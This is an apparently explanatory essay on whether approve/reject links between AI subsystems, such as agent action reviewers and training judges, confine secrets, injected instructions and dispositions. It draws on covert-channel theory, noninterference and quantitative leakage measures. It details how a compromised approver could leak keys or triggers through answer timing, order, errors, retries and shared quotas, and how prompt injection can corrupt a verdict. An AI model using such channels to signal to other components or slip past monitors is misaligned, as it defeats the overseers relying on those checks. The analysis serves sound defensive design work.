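# Whether approval-only interfaces between AI subsystems confine information and influence

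## What an approval-only interface is and what it is meant to confine

An approval-only interface connects two parts of an AI system and lets one part answer the other's proposals only with "approve" or "reject". The arrangement has three roles. The proposer submits an action or a text, and the approver returns one of the two answers. The actor, a person or a piece of software, then follows the answer by running the command, sending the message or doing nothing.

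People build such links mostly to catch mistakes. Some also expect them to provide confinement, which means preventing a program from passing what it knows to anyone not entitled to it. They expect this because a channel that carries two words seems to have no room for a password, a persuasive argument or a goal. Computer scientists have examined such expectations since *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described how an untrusted program on a shared computer could leak data through unlikely paths, including its own invoice.

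### Approvers already in use

Many approvers today check an agent, meaning a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes an example in the Chrome browser. A planning model reads web pages and proposes the next step. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives metadata about the proposed action and approves or rejects it, and the browser executes what the critic approves. The planner, critic and browser closely match the roles of proposer, approver and actor.

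OpenAI's coding agent Codex requests approval only when an action would reach outside its sandbox, the restricted part of the computer where it can act without approval. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and a reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar checker, which became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a first stage that outputs a single token, the smallest unit of text a language model produces, which is yes to block the action or no to allow it.

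None of these products is approval-only in the strict sense. Chrome's critic sends feedback with a rejection so that the planner can reformulate its plan. Codex's reviewer returns a written rationale, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation adds that the system reports a timeout separately from a denial, as a third answer. Claude Code also receives the reason for a denial, and control passes to a person after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session. The explanations are useful. In OpenAI's snapshot, 4 of the 7 denied actions continued by a safer route. But an explanation can carry far more information than a yes or no, so anyone who wants a guarantee based on the narrowness of the link would first have to restrict what the reviewer can send.

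Approvals also occur in training. A judge model compares another model's outputs and marks which it prefers, and the training procedure, which is the actor here, adjusts the other model accordingly. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes this link as carrying one bit per sample. Databases used the same pattern long before language models. A system that keeps copies of its records on several machines may ask every copy to vote on a change and commit it only if all agree. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which a main agent assigns a separate, isolated model to each file and receives only a true or false answer about whether the file contains an invoice.

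### Secrets, manipulation and goals

Three different hopes attach to these designs, and a link can satisfy one while failing another.

The oldest aim of an approval-only interface is to keep secrets in. Babcock's *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of slides on running untested and possibly superintelligent systems, presents a few multiple-choice questions as the strictest possible policy, because a few bits of output leave "no room to hide messages or tricks". Babcock credits Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), which brought Lampson's confinement problem to AI. Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* built a scheme on one-bit answers, but a later edit to the post withdrew the scheme. Babcock's wording covers only a small number of questions, so it does not apply to a link that answers hundreds of proposals every day.

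A separate aim is to block manipulation. The usual threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model that reads the text follows them. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that splits an agent into a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model, which chooses the actions. The quarantined model can pass the privileged one only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The reasoning is that an instruction needs some free text, so a true-or-false value cannot contain one. The defense cut the attacks' success rate to zero for all three agents tested, from 31.7% for shopping, 63.0% for calendar and 98.9% for bug-fixing. The shopping and calendar agents did their jobs as well as before,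 but the bug-fixing agent's pass rate dropped from 68.3% to 45.0%, even though its link also carried file names and line numbers, which is much more information than a yes or no.

The result is strong for injected commands but does not cover false information. Jacob and colleagues concede that an adversary could still induce the quarantined model to pass on misleading values. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, finds the same limit in a formal model where one model only answers queries about untrusted content, and an injection can do no more than corrupt an answer. That is still serious for an approver, because a corrupted "approve" on a proposed bank transfer gives the attacker what they wanted.

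Finally, designers would like an approval-only interface to keep a bad disposition, meaning a lasting tendency such as a preference or an aim, within the component that has it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues for building advanced AI from many separate, task-focused services instead of one general agent. Independent services can review and test each other's work, and diversity among them can prevent collusion. This argument depends on the components being different, and limiting them to verdicts does not make them different. The limit may still seem to add safety, because it leaves them no words in which to agree on a plan. Google builds both Chrome's planner and its critic on Gemini, and OpenAI describes its reviewer as a Codex agent with a narrower job. Any tendencies two such models share are present before they exchange a verdict. When verdicts are used in training,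 they also change the model that receives them. Magistrali and colleagues and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both report judges that passed on a preference this way.

### Narrow in one direction

An approval-only interface is narrow only from approver to proposer. The approver receives the whole proposal, because it cannot judge a command or contract it does not have. If a proposal is 1,000 characters long, stored at 8 bits each, the approver receives 8,000 bits and returns one.

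Jacob and colleagues leave the same direction open in their design because, they argue, the quarantined model has no control over the choice of actions, so an attack on it does not harm the agent overall. This reasoning does not apply to an approver, whose answer decides whether the action happens. An attack succeeds if the proposal gets the approver to give the wrong answer.

Designers respond by trimming what the approver receives. Chrome's critic gets no unfiltered web content. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the outputs of its tools, leaving the user's messages and the bare commands, so that the agent's arguments cannot influence the checker. OpenAI keeps more, giving its reviewer user messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Trimming also removes useful context, so Anthropic's checker cannot verify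 whether an agent looked up a job number or made it up. The approver must still see the proposed action, in wording the proposer chose.

How well the interface protects a secret depends on which subsystem holds it. If the proposer holds it, the interface doesn't keep it from the approver, since the proposer can write it into a proposal. If the approver holds it, the proposer gets one of two answers per proposal, but it chooses what to propose and so influences what each answer is about.

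### Bits, entropy and capacity

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures in bits how much an answer can reveal. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip, and also the information gained by seeing the result. Three fair coin flips have eight equally likely outcomes, so seeing the results gives 3 bits. In general, $n$ bits distinguish $2^n$ equally likely possibilities.

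Most coins of interest are not fair. Suppose a coin lands heads 5% of the time. An outcome of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a head, being rare, carries about 4.32 bits and a tail only 0.07. The average over many tosses is the coin's entropy:

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

This comes to about 0.29 bits per toss for the 5% coin and exactly 1 bit for the fair coin, the maximum for any two-sided coin.

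Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Imagine that a friend tosses a fair coin behind a screen and calls out the result, but calls it wrongly one time in ten. Before the call the listener faces 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards some doubt remains, equal to the entropy of a 10% coin, or about 0.47 bits. The call has removed the difference:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

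Here $X$ is the coin, $Y$ is the friend's call, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the coin that remains once the call is known. If the friend is wrong half the time, the call doesn't reduce uncertainty about the coin, so the mutual information is zero.

Capacity is the most information a channel can carry per use, which is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input, $C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$. With the unreliable friend, the best input is a fair coin, so the capacity is 0.53 bits per call. Had the friend been tossing the 5% coin, each call would have conveyed only about 0.12 bits, but the capacity would have been the same because the screen, the voice and the error rate were unchanged. Shannon proved that a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired by spreading the message over enough uses, so noise that leaves some capacity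 slows a leak but does not stop it.

If $X$ is a secret and $Y$ is an approver's answer, the answer can reveal no more about the secret than the answer's own entropy, which is at most 1 bit when there are two possible answers. This limit holds whatever the secret is and however clever the two parties are. It applies only to the value of the answer, not to when the answer arrives or what else the approver does in the meantime.

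### Lampson's note of 1973

Lampson was writing about computers that many people shared. A customer runs someone else's program, which Lampson calls the service, and gives it confidential data, for example to work out a tax return. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Bad work leaves evidence in the wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no evidence.

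Lampson lists the ways a service can leak data to its owner, numbering them from 0. A service with memory can store the data until the owner next calls it (0). It can also write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory (1), write them to a temporary file that the owner reads before the job ends (2), or send them as a message to a process the owner controls (3). More subtly, it can encode data in the amounts on its bill, because the owner must get a copy (4). A strict format for bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson recognized that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

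Leak 5 needs only permission to read a file. Many systems refuse to open a file for reading while another program has it open for writing, so one program can signal another by holding a file open or leaving it closed. Lampson's protocol uses three files. The sender holds the data file open for a 1 or leaves it closed for a 0, then opens a second file to show that the bit is ready. The receiver tries to open the data file, notes whether the attempt fails, and opens the third file to confirm that it has read the bit. Both then reset their signals and go on to the next bit. In leak 6, the service varies its load on the machine, and a program running at the same time observes the slowdown. This channel is noisy, but coding gets the message through as long as the effect is not zero.

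Lampson calls these "six examples", apparently leaving out number 0, which he removes with a rule of its own: a confined program must keep no memory between calls. He sorts the channels into three kinds:

- Storage channels use something the operating system keeps, such as a file or a lock, which the service can write and an outsider can read.
- Legitimate channels have a proper purpose, such as the bill.
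- Covert channels were never meant to carry information, such as the effect on the machine's load.

Later usage is broader, and a covert channel is any path that carries information although nobody designed it to, or that carries information in a way its design forbids. This definition includes both storage channels and timing channels.

Lampson's first remedy is *total isolation*, which forbids a confined program to call any other program. This would suffice, but he dismisses it as impractical because even a routine request to the operating system can leak information. *Transitivity* relaxes the rule by letting a confined program call others as long as each is either trusted or also confined. The operating system then has to be trusted, and somebody has to find and block every channel through it. Lampson proposes two further rules for legitimate and covert channels. *Masking* requires that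 the caller determine everything the confined program puts into them. *Enforcement* requires the operating system to make the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or adding spurious disk activity. He expected enforcement to be expensive. A customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit the capacity of the covert channels.

Masking the bill means that the customer decides what to pay. Lampson admits this sounds absurd, but defends it by pointing out that the service "has the right to reject the call", just as a supplier may turn down a purchase order. But accepting or rejecting the call is a one-bit answer, and if the service examines the customer's data before it decides, that answer can depend on the data. The service's owner can then learn something about the data by seeing whether a bill ever came. Lampson does not pursue this problem. He suggests that a trusted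 intermediary might compute the bill from a published specification, and a similar rule for refusals would prevent the leak by leaving the service no discretion.

An approval-only interface outputs only that leftover bit. The approver corresponds to Lampson's service, which holds data it must not pass on, and the proposer corresponds to the service's owner. The approver's answer is a legitimate channel, like the service's bill. Masking that channel would mean letting someone without access to the confidential files dictate the answer, which would leave little reason to have an approver that can read them. If a fixed public rule applied to public facts settles every case, the answer leaks nothing, but the approver has no judgement to exercise. If the approver is there for its judgement, the remaining option is Lampson's less demanding alternative of bounding the channel's capacity.

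The covert channels around the answer are also hard to close. *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, summarises Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson. Lipner concluded that designers can close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones reduces performance unreasonably and may be impossible where programs share physical resources.

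Dongol gives a recent example in which a user approves the exact text of a reply and a monitor lets through one message that matches it. An injected instruction makes the agent try to send a private value first. If the value differs from the reply, the monitor blocks it and the reply leaves at its planned step. If the two are identical, the injected message passes and the reply leaves one step early. An attacker who sees only the messages receives the same text either way, so the approval is secure against them. An attacker who also sees the timing learns whether the private value equals the reply. Dongol proved both results with a proof-checking program.

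### An example with fixed numbers

In a hypothetical company, a planning system submits 500 proposals a day to an approver. The approver can read files that the planner isn't allowed to read, including a 128-bit cryptographic key and a schedule showing which of eight audits comes next. If every key and every audit is equally likely, the planner has 128 bits of uncertainty about the key and 3 bits about the next audit. The planner receives the approver's answer to each proposal and can measure how long it took.

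| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Proposals | 500 a day |
| Rejections | 5%, or 25 a day |
| Borderline proposals, where either answer would be defensible | 10%, or 50 a day |
| Time to answer | 0 to 10 seconds |
| Precision with which the planner can read that time | 10 milliseconds, or 1,000 distinguishable delays |
| Long secret | a 128-bit key |
| Short secret | one of eight audits, 3 bits |

The rejection rate is realistic but not taken from any one product. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer denied about 1% of the requests that reached it. Anthropic reports that human users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so the rate depends heavily on what needs approval.

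The two secrets differ in length and in how much a small leak reveals. An attacker who learns a few bits of the key still has an enormous number of candidates to try, but three well-chosen answers can reveal the audit completely. On an ordinary day, the planner gets those answers within the first few minutes.

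## Deciding what must not cross and how much is too much

For each secret its approver can read, the company in the example can either forbid the planner to learn anything about it or allow a leak up to some maximum. A ban is easier to state and check, but an approver that uses the secret in its work will break it. A maximum lets the approver use the secret, but someone has to choose the unit and the number.

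### Forbidding all flow

Goguen and Meseguer defined the ban precisely in 1982 and called it noninterference. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides, gives the definition for two groups of users on one computer. Staff, for example, do not interfere with visitors if, after any sequence of commands, the visitors see exactly what they would have seen without the staff's commands.

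Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes this as an equation. A machine starts in state $s_0$ and runs through a sequence of actions $\alpha$. Someone, written $\mathrm{dom}(a)$, then performs one more action $a$ and reads the output. The function $\mathrm{purge}$ deletes from $\alpha$ every action by a party that must not influence that person. The machine is secure if, for every $\alpha$ and every $a$,

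$$\mathrm{output}(\mathrm{run}(s_0,\alpha),a)=\mathrm{output}(\mathrm{run}(s_0,\mathrm{purge}(\alpha,\mathrm{dom}(a))),a)$$

In the example, $\alpha$ might include a compliance officer entering the next audit in the schedule, and $a$ might be the planner's proposal to move stock out of a warehouse. Purging deletes the officer's entry, and noninterference holds only if the planner gets the same answer with and without it. But suppose the approver reads the schedule to stop anyone from emptying a warehouse just before its audit. It will reject the proposal if that warehouse is next to be audited and approve it otherwise. The answer then depends on the officer's entry, so a single such proposal violates noninterference even though the approver is working as intended.

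If $A(p,s)$ is the answer to proposal $p$ when the secret is $s$, noninterference means $A(p,s)=A(p,s')$ for every proposal and every pair of secrets. An approver that satisfies this could do the same work without the file, so noninterference is a good rule for secrets the approver doesn't need. For example, the approver probably never needs the digits of the cryptographic key, so the company can store the key where the approver can't access it. The answers then cannot depend on the key, however badly the approver behaves.

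The rule is too coarse for secrets the approver does need. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) compares a login program, which reveals only whether a guess matches the password, with a program that prints the password. Both violate noninterference, which gives no way to rank them by how much they leak.

### Permitting some flows

Rushby extends the definition to systems that need an exception, such as one where information may pass from Top Secret to Confidential through a trusted component called a downgrader, but never directly. An approver that reads confidential files is a downgrader that can give only two answers. The extended condition restricts the route that information takes but not the amount, and Rushby treats how such components should behave as a separate problem.

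A release policy can fill the gap by listing what the approver may reveal, such as whether a proposal conflicts with the audit schedule. Dongol objects that every task needs a new policy, and instead compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys instructions hidden in untrusted content. Only what the real agent reveals beyond the reference counts as a leak. For example, suppose an assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. It passes even when a hidden instruction triggers the sending, because a genuine request would have revealed the same calendar. It fails if the instruction also makes it send a private reset code. The test works well for leaks that an attack adds, but it doesn't help with an approver whose honest answers give away the next audit, since the reference would give the same answers.

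Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels an agent's data as secret or public and checks the labels before each action. They consider noninterference too restrictive, because it would in effect stop an agent writing anything public once it had read anything secret. FIDES instead enforces a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which blocks direct copying of secret data but does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of action. This is the wrong property for an approver, which copies nothing and leaks information only through its choice between two public words. It may still be a fair compromise for an agent that handles long documents.

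Dongol proved that this gap exists with a plan that sends the attacker a constant, 1 or 0, depending on another model's answer. Both constants are public, so every message passes the label check. But an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, and the constant then reveals the answer to the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of information flow in agents, adds that an attacker can leak information efficiently through such choices.

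FIDES also ranks outputs by how much information they can carry, with true-or-false values lowest, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. A policy may let a true-or-false answer drawn from untrusted text decide an important action, on the grounds that the text's influence is at most 1 bit. This limit applies to a single answer, and the planner in the example receives 500 a day.

### Two ways to measure a leak

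The usual measure is Shannon leakage, the mutual information between the secret $S$ and what the observer sees, $O$. For a program that always gives the same output for the same secret, this is zero exactly when noninterference holds. In 2009 Geoffrey Smith argued that values above zero can badly misrepresent the danger, in an analysis that Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, reproduces. An attacker may care only about the chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before any output, the best guess is the likeliest secret, so the chance is $V(S)=\max_s p(s)$. Afterwards the attacker guesses the likeliest secret given the output, and the average chance is

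$$V(S\mid O)=\sum_o p(o)\,\max_s p(s\mid o)$$

Min-entropy leakage is $\log_2\big(V(S\mid O)/V(S)\big)$. One bit means that the chance of a correct guess has doubled.

Suppose the planner makes a proposal that the approver will reject only if audit 3 is next. A rejection, which happens one time in eight, reveals the audit, while an approval leaves seven candidates. The planner's chance of guessing correctly is therefore $\frac18\cdot 1+\frac78\cdot\frac17=\frac14$, up from one in eight, so the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit. The Shannon leakage is only 0.54 bits, because the planner usually gets an approval, which reveals little. Yasuoka and Terauchi get a similar gap for a login program with four possible passwords, where the Shannon leakage is 0.81 bits and the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit.

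A better-chosen proposal would draw a rejection for any of the first four audits, and it leaks 1 bit on both measures. Shannon leakage is more informative here because min-entropy leakage is the same for both proposals. A planner that keeps halving the list needs three answers, while one that tests the audits one at a time may need seven.

Smith's own pair of programs shows a much larger disagreement in the other direction. The programs apply to the 128-bit key if a compromised approver sends bits through a series of answers. An all-or-nothing approver sends the whole key if the key is a multiple of 8 and otherwise sends a fixed message. A partial approver always sends the last 17 bits.

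| | All-or-nothing approver | Partial approver |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 16.17 bits | 17 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key in one try | about 1 in 8 | 1 in $2^{111}$ |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 125 bits | 17 bits |

The 16.17 bits is an average. The one key in eight that is a multiple of 8 contributes $\frac18\times128=16$ bits, and the fixed message adds $\frac78\log_2\frac87\approx0.17$. A company that limited Shannon leakage to 16.5 bits would accept the approver that gives away the key one time in eight and reject the one that leaves it practically unguessable.

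The guessing measure also gives a simple bound for an approval-only interface. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009) proved in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* that the largest factor by which seeing the output can multiply the chance of a correct guess is a sum with one term for each possible output. Each term is the highest probability that any secret gives that output, so it is at most 1. With two possible outputs, one answer can therefore at most double the chance of a correct guess, and $n$ answers can multiply it by at most $2^n$. This holds even if the approver is random or erratic, and whatever the planner believed at the start.

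Capacity gives no such guarantee. The friend who miscalls one coin toss in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits per call, but each call raises the listener's chance of guessing the toss correctly from 50% to 90%, which is 0.85 bits on the guessing measure. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) proves that worst-case guessing leakage is never below capacity and can exceed it. Channels with different capacities can also have the same guessing leakage. Braun and colleagues give two noisy channels, with capacities of one third and two thirds of a bit, that both double the chance of guessing one of three equally likely secrets.

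Min-entropy leakage assumes that the attacker gets one guess, which Smith conceded may be the wrong number. An approver that always sends all but the last three bits of the key has almost the same min-entropy leakage as the all-or-nothing approver. If the planner can try several keys, the approver that sends part of the key helps it more, because only eight candidates ever remain. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing approver may be more dangerous, because the planner knows when it has the key and can wait until then to try it. A limit on leakage should therefore state how many guesses the attacker gets and what happens after a wrong one.

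A limit is also harder to verify than a ban. Two runs that differ in the secret and produce different outputs are enough to show a violation of noninterference. Yasuoka and Terauchi proved that no fixed number of runs is enough to show a violation of a leakage limit in general, and that checking a limit is very hard even for simple programs without loops. Nobody can analyse a large language model that way, so the factor of $2^n$ is more useful in practice, because it depends only on the number of answers, not on what happens inside the approver.

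### Short secrets and the small message criterion

Security limits are often set as rates, as in the official thresholds for trusted computer systems. Capacity is also a rate, and it describes very long transmissions. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) uses a simple example to show why capacity fails as a measure for short secrets.

Their channel sends one of two symbols at each use and never makes an error. The first use takes 1 tick, their unit of time, the next takes 2, then 4, then 8, doubling each time. After $n$ uses the channel has carried $n$ bits in $2^n-1$ ticks, so its capacity is

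$$C=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{n}{2^n-1}=0$$

But the first four uses deliver 4 bits without error in $1+2+4+8=15$ ticks. Moskowitz and Kang mention another channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterward, so its capacity is also zero.

Their channel resembles a common defence against password guessing, which doubles the wait after each attempt. If the example's approver doubled the wait after each answer, starting at 10 seconds, 128 answers would take far longer than the age of the universe, but the planner would have the three answers it needs for the audit after 70 seconds.

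Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a small message criterion for use alongside capacity. It specifies the message length, time allowed and accuracy that would make a leak harmful. The company might decide that in the month before an audit, the planner must not be able to name it with more than 25% accuracy. A blind guess is right 12.5% of the time and each answer can at most double that, so the limit is guaranteed only if no more than one of the roughly 15,000 answers the planner receives that month depends on the schedule.

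The definition of a covert channel affects what an investigator looks for. Hélouët and Roumy (2011), in *Covert channel detection using Information Theory*, reserve the term for a path that two cooperating users can use to send messages of any length. In one of their examples, a user can signal only once, which violates noninterference but doesn't count as a covert channel. A search for covert channels in their sense would miss this leak, even though one signal is enough to reveal a one-bit secret.

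### Which secrets a rate limit can protect

The table compares four secrets in the worst case, where the approver is compromised and puts one bit of the secret into every answer. The 500 answers arrive evenly over 24 hours, and the planner learns nothing from their timing. The model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training), each stored in 16 bits.

| Secret | Size | Time to send it at 500 answers a day | Can a rate limit protect it? |
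|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1.6 trillion bits | about 8.8 million years | Yes |
| Cryptographic key | 128 bits | about 6 hours | Only if the company replaces the key often |
| Choice of next audit | 3 bits | about 9 minutes | No |
| Trigger | 1 bit | about 3 minutes | No |

Even if the approver leaked a thousand times faster, copying the weights would still take thousands of years. A thief who wanted only a rough imitation of the model would need to extract less information, so the limit on leakage protects the weights but not everything the model can do.

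The risk to the key depends on how many answers the planner receives before the company replaces it. After 28 answers, or about 80 minutes, the planner's chance of guessing the key is at most 1 in $2^{100}$. After 128 answers, the planner may know the key for certain. Few companies would want to change a key every 80 minutes, and removing the approver's access to it is easier. How quickly a key can leak depends on the attacker's uncertainty about it, not on the length of the file. If the company had generated the key from one of 1,000 known passphrases, it would be a 10-bit secret and could leak in half an hour.

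No practical rate limit protects the audit, because a limit low enough to keep it secret would leave the approver almost unable to use the schedule. The company could use a fixed public rule to decide proposals that involve audits, or accept that the planner will learn which audit is next.

A trigger is a single fact that another component is waiting for, such as whether the human supervisors are away. The plan that depends on it is already in place, so one answer can set off the whole plan. Random errors don't help much, because if the approver's answer is wrong one time in ten, the planner still acts on the right information nine times in ten. The only adequate limit for a trigger is noninterference, which means the approver's answers must not depend on that fact at all.

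### Why a disposition has no size in bits

Dispositions such as preferences or aims don't fit in the table, because every measure above starts from a list of possible secrets and a probability for each, and nobody has agreed on such a list for dispositions. Stating whether a model favours a certain supplier takes 1 bit, but specifying the change to the model's weights that produces that preference could take billions. The amount that has to cross the link also depends on the receiver, since a planner built on the same model as the approver may already have the preference.

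Leakage also doesn't measure influence, because it describes what an observer knows. A planner could learn that the approver favours a supplier without coming to favour it. Training on the approver's verdicts could also give the planner that preference without the planner knowing where it came from.

A limit on dispositions therefore has to refer to behaviour. The company could write 10,000 test tasks in which several suppliers would be equally good choices, and record how often the planner picks each supplier before it has any contact with the approver. It could then require that no supplier's share rise by more than 2 percentage points after a month of approvals. With that many tasks, chance would rarely move a share so far. Unlike a limit in bits, this rule covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test, so a planner could comply and still have acquired a preference about something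 else.

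## Listing every path between the subsystems

The guarantee that $n$ answers can multiply the planner's chance of guessing a secret by at most $2^n$ holds only if the planner receives only those answers. In practice it also gets error messages, reads logs and can see how much stock is in each warehouse. The company has to find all of these paths before a limit on the answers does much to protect the secret. Engineers have missed such paths even in a system that one of them had just proved secure.

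### The disk quota

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), Millen recalls a meeting at MITRE, an American research organisation, about a kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, had to keep programs with different security clearances apart. Millen had just proved that it satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, which forbids programs from reading data above their clearance or writing data below it. The kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained that a highly cleared program could still signal to a less cleared one by using up the disk quota.

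Suppose the two programs share a limit on disk space. The highly cleared program fills the remaining space to send a 1 and leaves some free to send a 0. The other program reads the bit by trying to save a small file. Neither program opens a forbidden file, so neither breaks the model's rules. Millen found this "profoundly disturbing".

The proof was correct, but the model's rules applied only to things with a security label, such as files. The kernel's internal count of used disk space had no label. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) treats this as a general problem. Labelling the internal variables doesn't solve it, because their proper level changes with the programs that use them, and a tool that assumes fixed labels raises many false alarms. When analysts applied one such tool to SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, it flagged 68 flows,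 of which only 14 caused covert channels.

The company could repeat the mistake by proving only that the planner can never open the confidential files and that the official link carries only two words. Even if both are true, the planner could still learn about the next audit from a quota.

### Kemmerer's matrix

Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), avoids the problem by starting from whatever two programs share, whether or not anyone thinks of it as data. The method has five steps:

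1. List every attribute of every shared resource, one to a row. A single file may need several rows, because one program might see only its size and another only whether it is locked.
2. List every operation the programs can perform, one to a column.
3. Mark a cell R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies the attribute.
4. Add the indirect reads. If one operation reads an attribute that another modifies, it may learn about anything the other operation read, so it gets an R in those rows too. Repeat until no new marks appear.
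5. Examine each attribute that one party can modify and another can read.

Kemmerer illustrates the fourth step with a login operation that reads the password file and updates a list of active users. A second operation reads only the list, but the list may depend on what the password file contains, so the second operation gets an R in the password row.

A storage channel requires an attribute that both parties can access, a way for the sender to change it and a way for the receiver to detect the change. The analyst can read these from the matrix. The two parties also need a way to start the exchange and stay synchronized, and finding one takes what Kemmerer calls "imagination and insight". For a timing channel, the receiver needs a clock and the sender needs some control over how long the receiver waits.

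Kemmerer does not promise that the method finds every channel. Millen reports that people preferred it to the rival tools because they needed only a summary of a system's commands to apply it. The method is still taught, and UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) lists it among the standard ways to detect covert channels.

### The matrix for the planner and the approver

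Suppose the example's planner and approver run on the same cloud account. They share a computing quota, a cache and a store of notes, and the planner can read the activity log. A first matrix needs only four operations: the planner proposes, the approver decides, the actor executes, and the planner then looks at everything visible to it, including what happens to its next request. The fourth operation adds the marks in brackets.

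| Attribute | Propose (planner) | Decide (approver) | Execute (actor) | Look (planner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential files | | R | (R) | (R) |
| Proposal text | M | R | R | (R) |
| Answer | | M | R | R |
| Error code, abstention or missing answer | | M | R | R |
| Tries needed to get an answer | | M | | R |
| Order of answers | | M | | R |
| Shared computing quota | M | R, M | (R) | R |
| Shared cache | M | R, M | (R) | R |
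| Shared notes | M | R, M | (R) | R |
| Activity log | | M | M | R |
| Warehouse stock | | | M | R |

The planner gets an R in the bottom row, for the confidential files, because it reads them indirectly. The approver reads the files and writes an answer, the actor reads the answer and modifies the stock levels, and the planner reads the stock levels. The planner would get an R even if the company stopped sending it the answers, because it could still see whether the pallets had moved.

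The analyst usually finishes by crossing off any path that is legal, carries nothing useful to the receiver, or leads only from a program back to itself. Crossing off legal paths would be a mistake here. In the military systems for which Kemmerer's method was popular, a legal path meant that the receiver was entitled to whatever came through it. The planner is entitled to a verdict on its proposal but not to the audit schedule, and the word that gives the verdict can also reveal the schedule.

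A matrix is also only as accurate as the description it is built from. Gligor compared a matrix built from the manuals of Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. The company should therefore fill in its matrix from code and configuration files. If it rents the approver from a cloud provider and cannot see the code, it is safer to assume that customers share any resource the provider doesn't say it separates.

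### Errors, retries and order

An error code gives the approver a third possible response, besides approval and rejection. Gligor describes a classic case in Unix, which refuses to delete a directory that still contains files. A program with secret clearance can put a file in a directory or leave it empty, and a program with lower clearance can detect which by trying to delete the directory. No other user can interfere, so every bit arrives correctly.

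Failing to respond can carry information as well as an error can. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for monitoring everything that enters and leaves an AI data centre, predicts that one of the remaining leaks will be a machine that fails to respond to selected inputs and passes this off as a hardware or software fault. An approver could likewise fail to respond to proposals that concern the next audit. It could also abstain and refer them to a person, or fail twice before answering so that the number of tries carried the message.

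The company can close most of these paths by turning every failure, abstention and timeout into an ordinary rejection and allowing one submission per proposal. The company then loses some useful work to genuine faults. OpenAI's reviewer instead reports timeouts separately from denials, which helps an honest agent decide whether to try again.

An approver can send information through the order of its answers, which is easy to overlook because each answer looks normal. Ten answers can come back in 3,628,800 different orders, so an approver free to choose the order can send 21.8 bits, more than twice what the answers themselves can carry. Returning answers in the order of submission closes this path with few drawbacks, but the approver could still send information through the exact timing of each answer.

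### Quotas, caches, notes and logs

The computing quota works like Millen's disk quota. The approver can use up more of it by thinking longer about some proposals, and the planner can see how much is left. Queues have the same problem. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* warns that if clients can add requests to a queue of limited length and remove them, whether the queue is full can carry information. Giving each subsystem its own quota and queue removes the shared attribute but leaves some capacity unused.

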